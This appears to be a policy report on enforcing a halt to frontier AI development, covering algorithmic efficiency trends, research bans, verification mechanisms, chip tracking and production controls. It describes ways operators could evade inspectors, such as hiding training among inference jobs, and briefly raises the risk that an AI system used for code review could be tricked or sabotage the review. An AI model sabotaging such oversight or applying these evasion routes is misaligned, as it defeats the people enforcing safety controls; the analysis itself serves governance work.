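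| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly factor (range) | Years for a hundredfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Public recipes and data, runs up to 10^19 FLOP | 1.57 (1.49–1.65) | 10.2 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Pretraining methods, 2012–2023, extrapolated to large runs | 2.1 | 6.2 |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 3 (1.5–64) | 4.2 |
| Ho and colleagues | Models at the capability frontier | 6 (1–50) | 2.6 |
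| Epoch AI | Best guess for all training | 10 (2–50) | 2.0 |
| Scher | Best guess for catch-up | 20 (2–200) | 1.5 |

The uncertainty within a single estimate matters as much as the differences between estimates. Epoch AI's range alone allows from 14 months to more than six and a half years. *The Closing Window* (2026) gives historical estimates of the fall in required computation that range from threefold to 60-fold a year.

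All of these times assume that r stays the same under a halt. Researchers measured the rates when companies were free to look for better methods and the computation used to train notable models grew about fourfold a year. Gundlach and colleagues suspect that much of the apparent progress came from that growth, because bigger runs got more out of the same few inventions. A halt would stop the growth and restrict research. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) guesses informally that effort on frontier research would drop to 1–10% of its earlier level.

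The total fall in the computation needed for a capability depends heavily on whether the rate slows. Suppose the computation needed falls tenfold in the first year, and each later year's factor is the square root of the one before (10, then 3.2, then 1.8). The total fall would approach a hundredfold but never reach it. A capability that took 10^24 FLOP at the start would always take more than 10^22, whereas a constant tenfold rate would bring it to 10^22 in two years.

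The formula also sets no minimum on the computation needed, so it can't hold indefinitely. At tenfold a year, a run of 10^24 FLOP would shrink to 10^12 in twelve years, which one H100 could complete in a thousandth of a second. Ho makes a similar check on past progress. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so a tenfold rate would imply a millionfold gain in efficiency between two models whose designs are not that different. He thinks better data and scale dependence explain much of this gain but is not sure they account for all of it. The formula is most useful over a few years, for capabilities close to those already measured.

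### Capabilities nobody has built

For ASI, nobody knows the formula's starting value C₀, the computation that today's methods would need, or whether any amount would be enough. We can calculate from a measured rate how much lower the requirement would be in five years than it is now, but not whether it would then be below 10^24 FLOP.

The catch-up rates probably overstate r in this case. Part of the fall they record comes from distillation, which requires a stronger model to learn from. Epoch AI notes that if the best existing model took 10^25 FLOP, distillation can reproduce its abilities with less computation but can't make a new 10^25 FLOP run surpass them. A covert project aiming for ASI would have no stronger model to distill from. Mertens and colleagues also found that scale explained 80–90% of the performance of the best models up to March 2025. The leading model of early 2025 used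 almost 5,000 times as much training computation as the leading model of 2023.

Later developments weaken that last piece of evidence. The top model in the dataset was GPT-4.5, a very large model without reasoning training. Ho observes that capabilities have since improved without much growth in training computation, and Anthropic's Sam McCandlish says that some of the Claude models that advanced the frontier in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP. So methods can advance the frontier at a roughly constant scale. It is hard to say how fast they do so in terms of training computation, because companies rarely publish how much computation they use for post-training.

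A new method could also suddenly break the trend, as reasoning models recently did for capability scores. Ho and a colleague at Epoch AI estimated that the shift to reasoning models improved results on some science and mathematics tests by about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining computation would have, though these models use more computation per answer.

With a one-time gain of a factor of J, the formula becomes C₀ / (J × r^t). At threefold a year, a tenfold jump equals 2.1 years of ordinary progress, so the fall from 10^24 to 10^22 FLOP would take 2.1 years instead of 4.2. Historically, jumps seem to matter more than a smooth curve implies. In the reconstruction by Gundlach and colleagues, the move from LSTMs to Transformers alone accounts for 72% of the logarithmic gain, and most other changes are small. The average rate over such a history is a poor forecast for any particular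 five years, which might contain no big jump or one larger than a decade of small improvements.

Limits on training runs might make such a method harder to discover, because, as Gundlach and colleagues point out, an invention that depends on scale can look unimpressive in a small test. Josephson gives the example of multi-query attention, a way of saving memory that showed little benefit when researchers introduced it in 2019 but became important as models grew. The Transformer was easier to recognize. In experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, its lead over the LSTM was already growing in models with fewer than 30 million weights, which a single AI chip can train.

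## Whether algorithm research would continue and whether it can be banned

How fast training gets cheaper during a halt depends on how much research on algorithms continues. Governments could slow that research by taking away the chips it needs or by stopping the people who do it. MIRI's draft proposes both, on the view that neither would be enough alone.

### How many chips the research needs

Researchers usually test a new algorithm by training models with and without it. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates how much computation such tests have taken. Barnett cataloged 36 pretraining innovations that Meta and DeepSeek used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, or in their predecessors. For each innovation, he added up the FLOP used to train every model for the original paper and calculated the combined speed of the chips used.

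The amounts of compute are mostly small. The experiments that produced the Transformer used about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, on a single machine less than a tenth as fast as one H100. At the speed MIRI assumes, one H100 could repeat them all in about 11 hours. Barnett found that half of the innovations would still have been possible if nobody had been allowed more than eight H100s. A cap on total operations at the level of GPT-2's training run, around 10^21 FLOP, would also have allowed half of them. MIRI's draft leaves clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored, and a cluster of 16 could do 10^21 FLOP in about 17 hours.

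Nine of the innovations took almost no computation to test, because they are faster ways of calculating the same result and a few training steps are enough to check them. Some still need many chips at once. Testing ZeRO, a way of dividing a model's training among chips, took a cluster about as powerful as 50 H100s.

These totals could understate or overstate what research requires. Papers rarely report failed experiments, and Barnett counted only the paper that introduced each idea, not the later work that confirmed it in bigger models. He also had no data on post-training or on methods that companies kept secret. But the researchers he studied had little reason to economize on compute. Under a cap, they could abandon weak ideas sooner or run fewer chips for longer. Barnett works at MIRI and co-wrote its draft, and his conclusion that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow progress dramatically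 supports the draft's ban on research. However, most of his inputs come from published papers, so others can check them.

Algorithm research also requires more computation each year. Excluding innovations that took almost none, the FLOP used per innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year and the speed of the hardware used grew about 2.1-fold, while chips became only about 1.3 times as cost-effective each year. If those trends continued until 2028, the median innovation would take around 1,000 H100s and 10^24 FLOP, and a cap of 16 chips would block far more than half of such work. The trend may partly reflect the hardware researchers had rather than what they needed, since those with more hardware tended to run bigger experiments.

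### Whether a shortage of chips would stop it

Discovering an idea takes less compute than finding out whether it works in a large model. Scher cites Google's Jeff Dean and Noam Shazeer as saying that many ideas do well in small experiments but scale poorly. Gundlach and colleagues found that some of the most valuable inventions deliver their full benefit only in large runs. A group that wants to be sure a method works before committing a long training run to it therefore needs more chips, which makes the group easier to detect.

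Economists describe this as a question of whether labor can replace computing power in research. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use a standard formula for the total research effort F:

F = [γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ]^(1/ρ).

K is the computing power available for research, L is the amount of skilled labor, and γ is the weight of computing power relative to labor. ρ determines how easily each can replace the other. Economists usually report it as the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ). If σ is above 1, more or better researchers can make up for missing chips. If σ is below 1, the scarcer input limits progress.

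Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their spending between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies bought far more of it per employee. This gives a σ of 2.58, which suggests that chips and labor can easily substitute for each other. Whitfill and Wu then repeated the estimate, replacing raw computing power with the number of experiments close in size to a company's largest training run. Those experiments became more expensive because the largest runs grew so fast. This version gives a σ of −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

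Both estimates rest on only 27 observations, one per company per year. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training, a ratio that comes from a news report about OpenAI in 2024. They don't claim to know which estimate is right.

Tom Davidson's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) gives reasons to doubt that a fixed stock of chips would tightly limit how much AI researchers could speed up software progress. Studies of other industries put ρ, which measures how easily labor can replace capital, between about −1.2 and −0.15. Applied to AI, those values would cap the speed-up at somewhere between 2 and 100 times, even with an unlimited supply of brilliant researchers. Davidson finds a cap below 10 implausible because such researchers could design better experiments,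 run smaller ones and stop failures early. He thinks ρ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0, but warns that nobody has tested the formula behind these estimates over such a wide range of inputs.

Davidson also disputes that research depends on experiments near the frontier. Over the past decade, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the world could run fewer such experiments. If research depended on them, algorithmic progress should have slowed, but it didn't. This is a good reason to doubt Whitfill and Wu's second estimate, though it doesn't establish the first.

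The formula also gives a rough estimate of how a chip shortage would affect research. Suppose a halt cuts the chips available for research to a hundredth, the number of researchers stays the same, and the two inputs have equal weight. If σ is zero, research effort falls to 1% of its former level. In Davidson's preferred range it falls to between 6% and 10%, and with a σ of 2.58 it falls to 35%. A ban on research would therefore add little in the first case, but most of the slowdown would have to come from it in the last.

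The need for frontier-scale tests would also limit a covert project during a halt less than it limits a leading company today. A covert project with 1,000 chips only needs methods that work on 1,000 chips, and it can test them at close to that size. Its main difficulty is that experiments take chip time away from training.

DeepSeek shows that developers can do a lot under restrictions on hardware. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), one of several works to use the company as an example, compares DeepSeek-V3, which took 2.8 million chip-hours to train, with Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, which took 30.8 million on better chips and performed no better. But 2.8 million chip-hours would keep 16 chips busy for about 20 years, so DeepSeek's success with fewer chips than its rivals doesn't show what a hidden group with almost none could do.

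In September 2026, Chan, Winter and colleagues, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, wrote in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) that the evidence was still mixed. They say we don't yet know whether experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. A shortage of chips would probably slow research a good deal, but half of Barnett's innovations fit on hardware nobody would monitor.

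### What MIRI would ban

MIRI's draft divides restricted research into two classes. Researchers may continue controlled research if their government monitors it and shares it with the technical body's Research Controls division, but banned research must stop. The division can change which research falls into each class as circumstances change. Governments must also prevent people from funding, teaching, publishing or hosting banned work. Otherwise a company in one country could hire someone in a second to operate chips in a third, and each government could deny responsibility.

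Scher and colleagues worry about sudden jumps as well as gradual progress. They cite an estimate that the Transformer alone cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. The draft also allows restrictions on approaches other than deep learning, such as designs modeled on the brain. People learn from much less data than today's models do, which Scher and colleagues take as a sign that much more efficient algorithms exist.

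The ban also covers some research that would not make models smarter but could make the halt harder to enforce. Decentralized training could let developers work outside monitored facilities. More efficient chips would let a data center do the same work with less electricity, making it easier to hide. New ways of making chips could create a supply that nobody tracks. Scher's later paper on verification lists chip design only as research that an agreement might restrict.

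Extending the monitoring to chips would greatly increase the number of people to watch. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical. The largest chip companies employ about a million people. MIRI therefore suggests monitoring those companies rather than individual engineers, since a few people could hardly build a chip factory. Watching everyone with basic technical knowledge of AI would mean watching millions or tens of millions of people.

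Each country would set its own penalties. Scher and colleagues expect that these may have to be severe, and suggest that governments consider extending the concept of crimes against humanity to deliberate attempts to build ASI. They also want to offer researchers better alternatives, and cite as a precedent the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994 to keep former Soviet weapons scientists employed in peaceful work.

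### How inspectors would check

Scher examines how governments could verify such a ban and considers three kinds of violator. A state might run a secret project with good security and hidden data centers. An established company such as OpenAI or DeepSeek has great expertise but generally obeys the law. A rogue academic has few resources and would probably progress slowly, unless the work led to a new approach to AI. Scher lists 28 mechanisms, some of which only support verification.

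| Target | Mechanisms | Examples | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, intelligence gathering, interviews, search warrants | Small groups leave few traces |
| Declared organizations | 12 | Automated code review, resident auditors, registration of research plans | Reaches only known organizations |
| Declared chips | 5 | Review of training code, monitoring of running models | Does not reach hidden chips |
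| Spread of methods and models | 3 | Better security for algorithms, data and model weights | Delays a covert project but cannot show that it has stopped |

Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be the most effective against covert projects. Many people would know about a large project, and one of them may talk. He would encourage this with money and protection, following a US program for reporting financial crime. That program pays informants 10–30% of the penalties collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Countries could also offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. None of this helps much against a researcher working alone.

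At declared organizations, an AI system could read the code, experiment logs and research documents. It would report only its findings, such as that a program contains a new training algorithm, so foreign inspectors would not see trade secrets. Inspectors would still need proof that the organization had submitted all of its code, and they would need to know that nobody could trick the AI system and that it would not sabotage the review.

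The whitelist check on declared training runs could also expose research done elsewhere. Someone who discovers a method on a few hidden chips might need a large monitored data center to get its full benefit, and would then have to show inspectors the code. The check fails if they have a hidden data center big enough for the final run.

Inspectors who suspect a site may not be able to enter it. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives its members the right to request short-notice inspections that the inspected state can't refuse, but Scher notes that no member has ever used this right. MIRI's draft requires the Executive Council to approve an inspection by consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own site.

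Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of the size that was enough for half of Barnett's innovations. Verification could make research harder to organize, pay for and use at scale, but it could not show that none was taking place.

### Law, money and stigma

A ban could greatly reduce research even if inspectors missed many violations, because most researchers want a legal job and investors don't want to fund a crime. On this basis, Scher guesses that research effort would fall to 1–10% of its earlier level, though he calls the figure speculative and says it depends on how credible enforcement is.

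No experiment or dataset supports the range, but the reasoning is sensible. Frontier research today depends on large salaries, expensive hardware and the open exchange of results, all of which would be hard to keep up illegally. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments start with funding and publication, and they expect social norms to matter too. Scientists have sometimes accepted limits voluntarily, as when biologists at the 1975 Asilomar conference agreed not to do certain dangerous experiments with recombinant DNA.

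If research effort fell to 10% of its previous level, progress might fall less steeply. Researchers duplicate one another's work, so the first few hundred may contribute more per person than the next few thousand. If progress did slow in proportion to effort, a threefold yearly gain in efficiency would shrink to about 12% a year.

The remaining effort would also be concentrated where stigma has the least effect. A state that secretly breaks the agreement can pay its researchers well, protect them from prosecution and tell them they are serving their country. Scher's estimate is of everyone's combined effort, so it is a poor guide to what one such project could achieve. He proposes that leaders publicly declare secret AI work a serious offense even when a superior orders it, which would at least make such a project harder to staff.

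### Theory, free speech and the nuclear precedents

Some research needs no AI chips. A mathematician can look for a better learning algorithm with pencil and paper, and MIRI concedes that a new approach to AI might take only a few researchers and ordinary computers. The usual reply is that ideas in machine learning are unreliable until someone tests them. Even the Transformer, though cheap to develop, took its inventors many training runs. This reply is weaker for methods outside deep learning, because nobody knows what tests they would need, and for improvements that a mathematical proof can confirm.

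A ban would also limit what people may publish and teach. Scher and colleagues point to the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which makes information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment someone thinks of it, even outside government. Courts have not settled whether this is constitutional. In 1979 the US government sued to stop the magazine The Progressive from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but dropped its lawsuit before the Supreme Court could rule. AI would be a harder case because its methods have many harmless uses and thousands of people already know them.

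Scher warns that governments could use some of these tools for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. MIRI would address this by keeping the ban narrow. But it is hard to tell in advance whether a result will make general-purpose AI more capable, so officials would have considerable discretion over what counts as banned.

Governments have also failed to stop some dangerous research. Physicists have published work on laser uranium enrichment for decades, even though it could make enrichment plants smaller and harder to find. The United States keeps some of the details secret. US export rules treated encryption as a weapon until 1996, but strong encryption spread anyway. These cases show that governments often tolerate open research despite a known danger. They are weaker evidence about whether a determined ban would work, because no government tried to end either field. Nuclear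 secrecy is also reinforced by the difficulty of obtaining and processing uranium, whereas anyone who has chips can use an AI algorithm.

### Secrecy or openness

Under Plan A, the AI Futures Project's alternative to a full halt, companies would instead publish almost everything about their research except the model weights and some of the data.

The main argument for full transparency is that regulators would make better decisions. A researcher at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, writes on the blog Planned Obsolescence that without it, METR had to justify each question to companies in advance by linking it to a specific risk. METR got carefully reviewed answers and could not even ask companies to describe their training process in detail. With full transparency, outsiders could discover dangers they hadn't thought to ask about, and competitors could point out violations as they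 happened.

Openness also makes a ban on particular methods easier to justify. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* says that American and Chinese regulators would ban only egregiously dangerous research, based on evidence that everyone could see. Companies would also have less reason to race for better algorithms if their competitors got them immediately.

The drawback of full transparency is that covert projects get the algorithmic advances too. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, a company thinks it may be able to build a model that keeps learning on the job from small amounts of data. The whole world soon knows, and the scenario describes the breakthrough as a potentially huge gift to any covert project. Plan A gives a very rough guess that about two-thirds of algorithmic progress would leak under full transparency, compared with 14% if researchers worked in sealed data centers that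 they could not leave.

They accept this because they consider bad regulation a bigger danger than covert projects. They would also try to avoid discovering the most dangerous methods, and would steer companies toward improvements that are hard to copy, such as huge collections of training tasks or methods that work only at large scale. That makes sense if regulators can recognize a dangerous line of research before it succeeds, since publication is irreversible.

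Secrecy would keep new methods from smaller groups but not from the states best able to build large covert projects. If only the American and Chinese governments knew a very efficient way to build ASI, each could use it in a hidden facility without the other knowing.

The dispute matters less for MIRI's halt, because the ban is supposed to prevent anyone from discovering new methods, but it still applies to what companies already know. Scher thinks that if companies kept their current methods from leaking, a covert group would have to start from public knowledge, perhaps several months behind the frontier. That would delay the group at first but not stop it from making progress afterwards. Full transparency would also be politically difficult. The METR researcher notes that it would require companies to give up extremely valuable secrets and the United States to give up much of its lead over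 China.

### When AI systems do the research

The case for a research ban relies on experts being rare, which would no longer hold if AI systems could do their work. MIRI wrote in 2025 that existing models did not obviously seem capable of substantially advancing the creation of superintelligence, but that judgment is much harder to defend now.

Chan and colleagues report that AI systems completed 26% of Anthropic's research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March. AI wrote over 80% of the company's approved code in May 2026, up from a few percent in January 2025. The best systems now finish research tasks that take human experts hours or days.

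Research has sped up less than these numbers might suggest. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic considered AI to have made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Writing code is only part of research. Interviewers for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) asked AI researchers what might hold automation back, and two said that telling good ideas from bad is harder than producing them.

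Better hardware doesn't necessarily make AI agents better at research. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) found that agents using eight H100s did no better than agents using weaker chips, with average scores of 4.26 and 4.51 respectively from an automated reviewer. The agents' weakness was experiment design. These results date from May, before the latest models, so they probably understate what agents can do at the end of the year.

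The companies expect automation to go further. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a trend toward systems that could design their own successors given enough computing power, although it says this is not inevitable. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted in September that it does not yet know how to reach full self-improvement safely. Chan and colleagues cite tentative extrapolations in which AI systems could do months-long research projects by mid-2028.

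According to Scher, most AI research now needs both experts and computing power, but after automation it would need only computing power. That would remove several of the best tools for enforcement. A covert project that needs few people has few potential whistleblowers, and interviews and employment records reveal little about copies of a model. Criminal penalties and stigma would still affect the person who starts the project, but that person would no longer have to recruit a team of experts willing to break the law.

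Governments could respond by controlling the models. Scher suggests preventing developers from building models that can do research, such as by limiting computer code to 5% of the training data and testing the trained model for research ability. Inspectors could also restrict declared chips to approved models, or scan what those models are doing for signs of forbidden research. People might object less to intensive monitoring of AI systems than of human researchers. But the tests can't reliably show what a model is unable to do, and users might disguise their work. Scher points out that the closest precedent for restricting chips to approved models, copy protection on digital media, has a poor record.

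None of these controls works on chips that inspectors don't know about. If the weights of a capable research model are already public when the agreement begins, a covert group can download them. Open models were about four months behind the best closed ones, according to a May 2026 analysis cited by Chan and colleagues, so waiting another year to sign an agreement could make far better automated researchers available to everyone.

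The group would still have to divide its chips between running the AI researchers and testing their ideas. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* treats these as separate inputs to progress, and a shortage of either can slow the work. Chan and colleagues estimate that a leading company has enough chips to run the equivalent of millions of top researchers once models reach expert level. A group with 16 H100s could run only a tiny fraction of that number and would have little computing power left for experiments. Automation therefore makes the number of hidden chips more important, because that number limits both how many AI researchers a covert project can run and how much they can test.

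## Finding and consolidating the chips that already exist

Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025, companies had sold AI chips with the combined computing power of about 20 million H100s, and that roughly 16 million H100-equivalents were probably installed and running. Its *AI chips* reports that the computing power sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year, which would bring the total sold to around 50 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026. Both totals are rough. Most estimates in *AI Chip Sales*, also from Epoch AI, have a 90% range spanning about a factor of two, and they include only dedicated AI chips from five designers.

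Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of this hardware in late 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the chips they use. About 72% of the computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself.

Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, which draws on satellite images and permits, covered an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing power in September 2026, at just 86 sites. The five largest have 4.4 million H100-equivalents between them, or about 9% of the estimated world total, including about 1.1 million at SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis. Governments could find many of the chips outside these 86 sites by asking the owners. This would be harder with small owners, and with any state that wants to hide its own chips.

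### How MIRI would find them

Under an appendix to MIRI's draft agreement, each government would search its own territory for every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, and other governments would check that it had not missed or concealed any. Officials searching their own country can demand records and enter buildings. Foreign inspectors need evidence that the host government can't easily control, so some methods are much more useful to one group than to the other.

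The search starts on the first day, when everyone with a cluster above the limit has to declare it. Authorities then compare the declarations with several years of sales records from chip designers such as Nvidia and Huawei and from server makers such as Dell and Supermicro. If a company bought 2,000 chips and declared 500, inspectors would ask where the other 1,500 went. Scher and colleagues argue that even secret government programs probably bought their chips through traceable channels at some point. But sales records don't show where a chip went after a resale, and smugglers have moved hundreds of thousands of chips into China.

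Power use and satellite images can reveal large data centers without their owners' help. Ten thousand H100s draw 7 megawatts, and the data center housing them needs roughly twice that. Sites of this size usually have their own substations and give off visible heat. Burying the power lines would take a long time, and the digging would show up in satellite images. Scher and colleagues propose sending inspectors to places with unusually high power consumption, including aluminum smelters, in case somebody has converted one into a data center.

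Finding smaller clusters would take something closer to police work. Undercover officers could pose as buyers or sellers of chips, and intelligence agencies could watch smugglers and repair shops. Governments could also buy chips outright, or offer cheap electricity to owners who move them into a monitored facility. An update to a chip's firmware, its built-in software, could make the chip report its location. Tavenner reports in *Should We Track AI Chips?* that US policymakers are increasingly interested in location checks as a way to catch smugglers. MIRI expects these checks to be less useful in a halt, because owners of existing chips could refuse the update and a capable state could probably defeat it.

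People can expose clusters of any size, because data centers need technicians, cooling engineers and hardware suppliers, any of whom might talk. Once investigators suspect a building, an inspection quickly shows whether it houses a cluster, because racks of servers and their cooling equipment are obvious from inside.

The table summarizes how Scher and colleagues rate each method. The ratings are their own judgments, not results from a trial.

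| Method | Cluster sizes for which it is very useful at home | Cluster sizes for which it is very useful to foreign inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory reporting | All above 16 | All above 16 |
| Sales and supply-chain records | 1,000 and up | All above 16 |
| Inspections | 100 and up | 100 and up |
| Interviews and human intelligence | 100 and up | None (some help at all sizes) |
| Satellites and aircraft | 10,000 and up | 10,000 and up |
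| Power monitoring | None (some help from 10,000) | 10,000 and up |
| Payment and storage offers | About 16–100 | None (some help at all sizes) |
| Undercover operations | About 16–100 | None |
| Black-market monitoring | About 16–100 | About 16–10,000 |
| Whistleblowers | None (some help at all sizes) | All above 16 |
| Location-reporting firmware | None (some help at 16–100) | None (some help at 16–100) |

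Payment offers and undercover operations work on private owners but do little against a government hiding its own chips. To find those chips, foreign inspectors would rely more on whistleblowers, sales records and black-market intelligence. Satellites and power data don't help find clusters of around 100 chips or fewer, whoever owns them.

Authorities would begin monitoring clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on day 1, those above 1,000 by day 10, those above 100 by day 100 and the rest within two years. The largest sites could usually keep operating where they are, with guards to stop anyone carrying chips out. Clusters below 1,000 H100-equivalents would have to move.

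For the smallest cluster in each group, these deadlines closely match the time needed to reach the Strict Threshold, which is about 12 days for a thousand H100s and 117 days for a hundred. Larger clusters would need less time. A cluster of 900 H100s could finish a forbidden run in 13 days, but authorities might not find it until day 100 if its owner failed to declare it.

### What the missing 1.5% amounts to

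The AI Futures Project's Plan A depends on a similar search. Scott Alexander reports on Astral Codex Ten that the project estimates the United States and China could locate 98.5% of existing chips. The share left unlocated depends on whose chips one counts and when.

| Stock of chips | H100-equivalents | Missing 1.5% |
|---|---|---|
| World, end of 2025 | 20 million | 300,000 |
| World, end of 2026 | 50 million | 750,000 |
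| United States, end of 2026 | 36 million | 540,000 |
| China, end of 2026 | 5 million | 75,000 |
| China, end of 2028 | 31 million | 470,000 |

The figures for 2026 and 2028 assume that the total keeps growing 2.5-fold a year and that each country keeps its present share.

The project's scenario gives a covert effort roughly 500,000 H100-equivalents. That is nearly seven times what China could hide today if 1.5% of its chips went undetected. By 2029, when the scenario's deal is made, 1.5% would be about 470,000, though the project may have reached its number another way. If the undetected share stays constant, each year of delay before an agreement multiplies the hidden stock by about 2.5.

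It is harder to judge whether 98.5% is realistic. A search would plausibly find the great majority of chips, because they are concentrated in a few companies and very large sites. But to know that only 1.5% are missing, inspectors would have to know the total to within 1.5%, and public estimates are far less precise. Full sales records would help a great deal but would not show every later owner.

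The estimate seems optimistic for China because of smuggling. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China by the end of 2025, equal to about a third of the country's computing power. Many of those chips are probably in ordinary data centers that a cooperative Chinese government could find. If the government wanted to hide them, American inspectors would have no reliable sales records to check against.

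Nobody could hide the whole 1.5% in one place, because a site with 750,000 H100-equivalents would be almost as big as Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Atlanta. The missing chips would have to be spread out, for example over 750 sites with a thousand each. Each site would be harder to spot, but investigators would have more people to question.

### How long old chips stay useful

A hidden stock of chips shrinks as the chips fail, unless its owners can replace them. Epoch AI says that AI hardware generally lasts several years, though the exact figures are controversial. It thinks many chips sold in 2023 or earlier are still in use. One critic puts the lifetime at about five years.

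A better-documented but different measure is the time from a leading chip's release to the publication of the last frontier model trained on it, which has a median of 3.9 years, according to Epoch AI. Developers stop using chips for frontier training because newer ones do more work per dollar and per watt, but the old chips can still do other work. A covert project that can't buy new chips would have good reason to keep running them.

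A simple model shows how much the lifetime matters. Suppose a fixed fraction of chips fails each year, the average life is L years, and better algorithms make each chip r times as useful per year. A hidden stock of N₀ chips is then worth

N₀ × (r × e^(−1/L))^t

of today's chips after t years. With an average life of five years, about 18% of the chips fail each year, so the stock loses value overall if algorithms improve by less than 22% a year.

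If training efficiency keeps tripling each year, as it has historically, the hidden stock becomes about 2.5 times as useful every year, even as chips fail. If a research ban slowed progress to 12% a year, the stock would instead become about 8% less useful each year, or stay roughly constant if the chips lasted ten years on average. Aging hardware therefore helps a halt only if the research ban also works. The owners could make the stock last longer by keeping some chips switched off as spares.

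Resale and repair make chips harder to find. AI companies replace chips that still work, and if those chips are resold, sales records may list only the first buyer. Scher and colleagues propose that governments buy even broken chips and certify their destruction, so that nobody can repair them for use in an unmonitored facility.

At the growth rate above, chips sold before 2025 make up only about a sixth of today's computing power, but that is still 8 million H100-equivalents, more than ten times the missing 1.5%.

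Very old chips add little computing power. Nvidia's P100, from 2016, cost a sixth as much as an H100 and does a seventeenth as much computation per dollar, so it would take about 1,600 of them to match 16 H100s. A cluster of old chips would also need more space and electricity than an equally capable modern one, which would make it easier to find.

Gaming hardware is a different problem because so many people own it. Matching 16 H100s would take roughly 50 to 160 gaming PCs. Epoch AI's count of dedicated AI chips doesn't include gaming PCs, and MIRI doesn't propose searching homes for them. Whether they add much to the hidden stock depends on how well machines linked by slow connections can train one model.

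### Checking what declared chips are doing

A monitored data center has far more computing power than a covert project would need. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, all of Colossus 2 could reach the Strict Threshold of 10^24 operations in 15 minutes. If inspectors accounted for 99% of its work, the other 1% would equal the output of 11,000 H100s and could reach the threshold in about 25 hours. Finding the chips is therefore little use unless inspectors can also check nearly everything the chips do.

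Inspectors would count the chips, seal the equipment and install tamper-proof cameras. They would also limit how much data can move between machines. In a large training run, thousands of chips constantly exchange updates to the model's weights, whereas a small group can answer users' questions with only a little text going in and out. A well-chosen limit would leave most inference unaffected but make large training runs very slow.

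Inspectors could also check what the chips were computing. The operator would record which model ran and what it produced, and inspectors would rerun a random sample on equipment they trust. If the results didn't match, the chips might have been doing something else. Alexander estimates that Plan A's monitoring technology would take one to two years to prepare.

The operator of a monitored site might hide small amounts of training among legitimate jobs, or use an approved model to produce training data for a covert project elsewhere. Reinforcement learning is particularly hard to police because the model's attempts at problems look like inference. An operator could run these attempts on declared chips and update the weights on hidden ones. Inspectors who only looked for training would miss this, so they would also need to know what the models were producing and where the output went.

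Under Plan A, data centers would have connections so slow that copying a model's weights over the network would take decades, and guards would search people for USB drives. But a center that serves the public still has to send out answers, and someone could train another model on those answers.

A government might also expel the inspectors and keep the chips. MIRI's draft requires a departing state to give up its large clusters or disable them, but that state might refuse. Scher and colleagues therefore mention stronger options that they left out of the draft:

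- switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's clusters
- locks on new chips that stop them working unless several countries keep renewing their permission
- data centers in third countries, which could seize or destroy the hardware if its owner left the agreement

The locks would not affect chips already in use, and either country might worry that the other would use a shutdown switch as leverage in an unrelated dispute.

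### Controlling new production

At the current rate of growth, new chips matter even more than old ones. If total computing power grows 2.5-fold a year, about a fifth of it was sold in the latest quarter, or some 800,000 H100-equivalents a week. Losing track of one week's production would hide slightly more computing power than the missing 1.5%.

Chip production is also much easier to watch than chips that are already scattered. It depends on TSMC, on ASML, whose lithography machines print circuits onto silicon, and on Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, which make most of the specialized memory in AI chips. Under Plan A, American and Chinese auditors in the factories would make sure that every new chip went to a monitored data center.

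China has a partly separate supply chain. US export controls cut Huawei off from TSMC, so it makes its Ascend chips at other plants. Ascend chips accounted for roughly 6% of AI chips in 2025. American inspectors would need access to those plants too, which China may be reluctant to give.

Governments could go further and cut chip production. In the forum discussion of the AI Futures Project's scenario, a staff member at Lightcone, which worked on the scenario, suggested slowing AI mainly by tightly limiting the supply of computing power. Algorithm research would continue, but with far less hardware for experiments.

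The most drastic proposal is to dismantle the advanced chip factories and lithography machines, which its proponent estimates would take 10 to 20 years to rebuild. The halt could then survive a political collapse for a while, because countries would have only the chips they already had. If the factories were left working, they could start supplying a new AI race as soon as the inspectors left.

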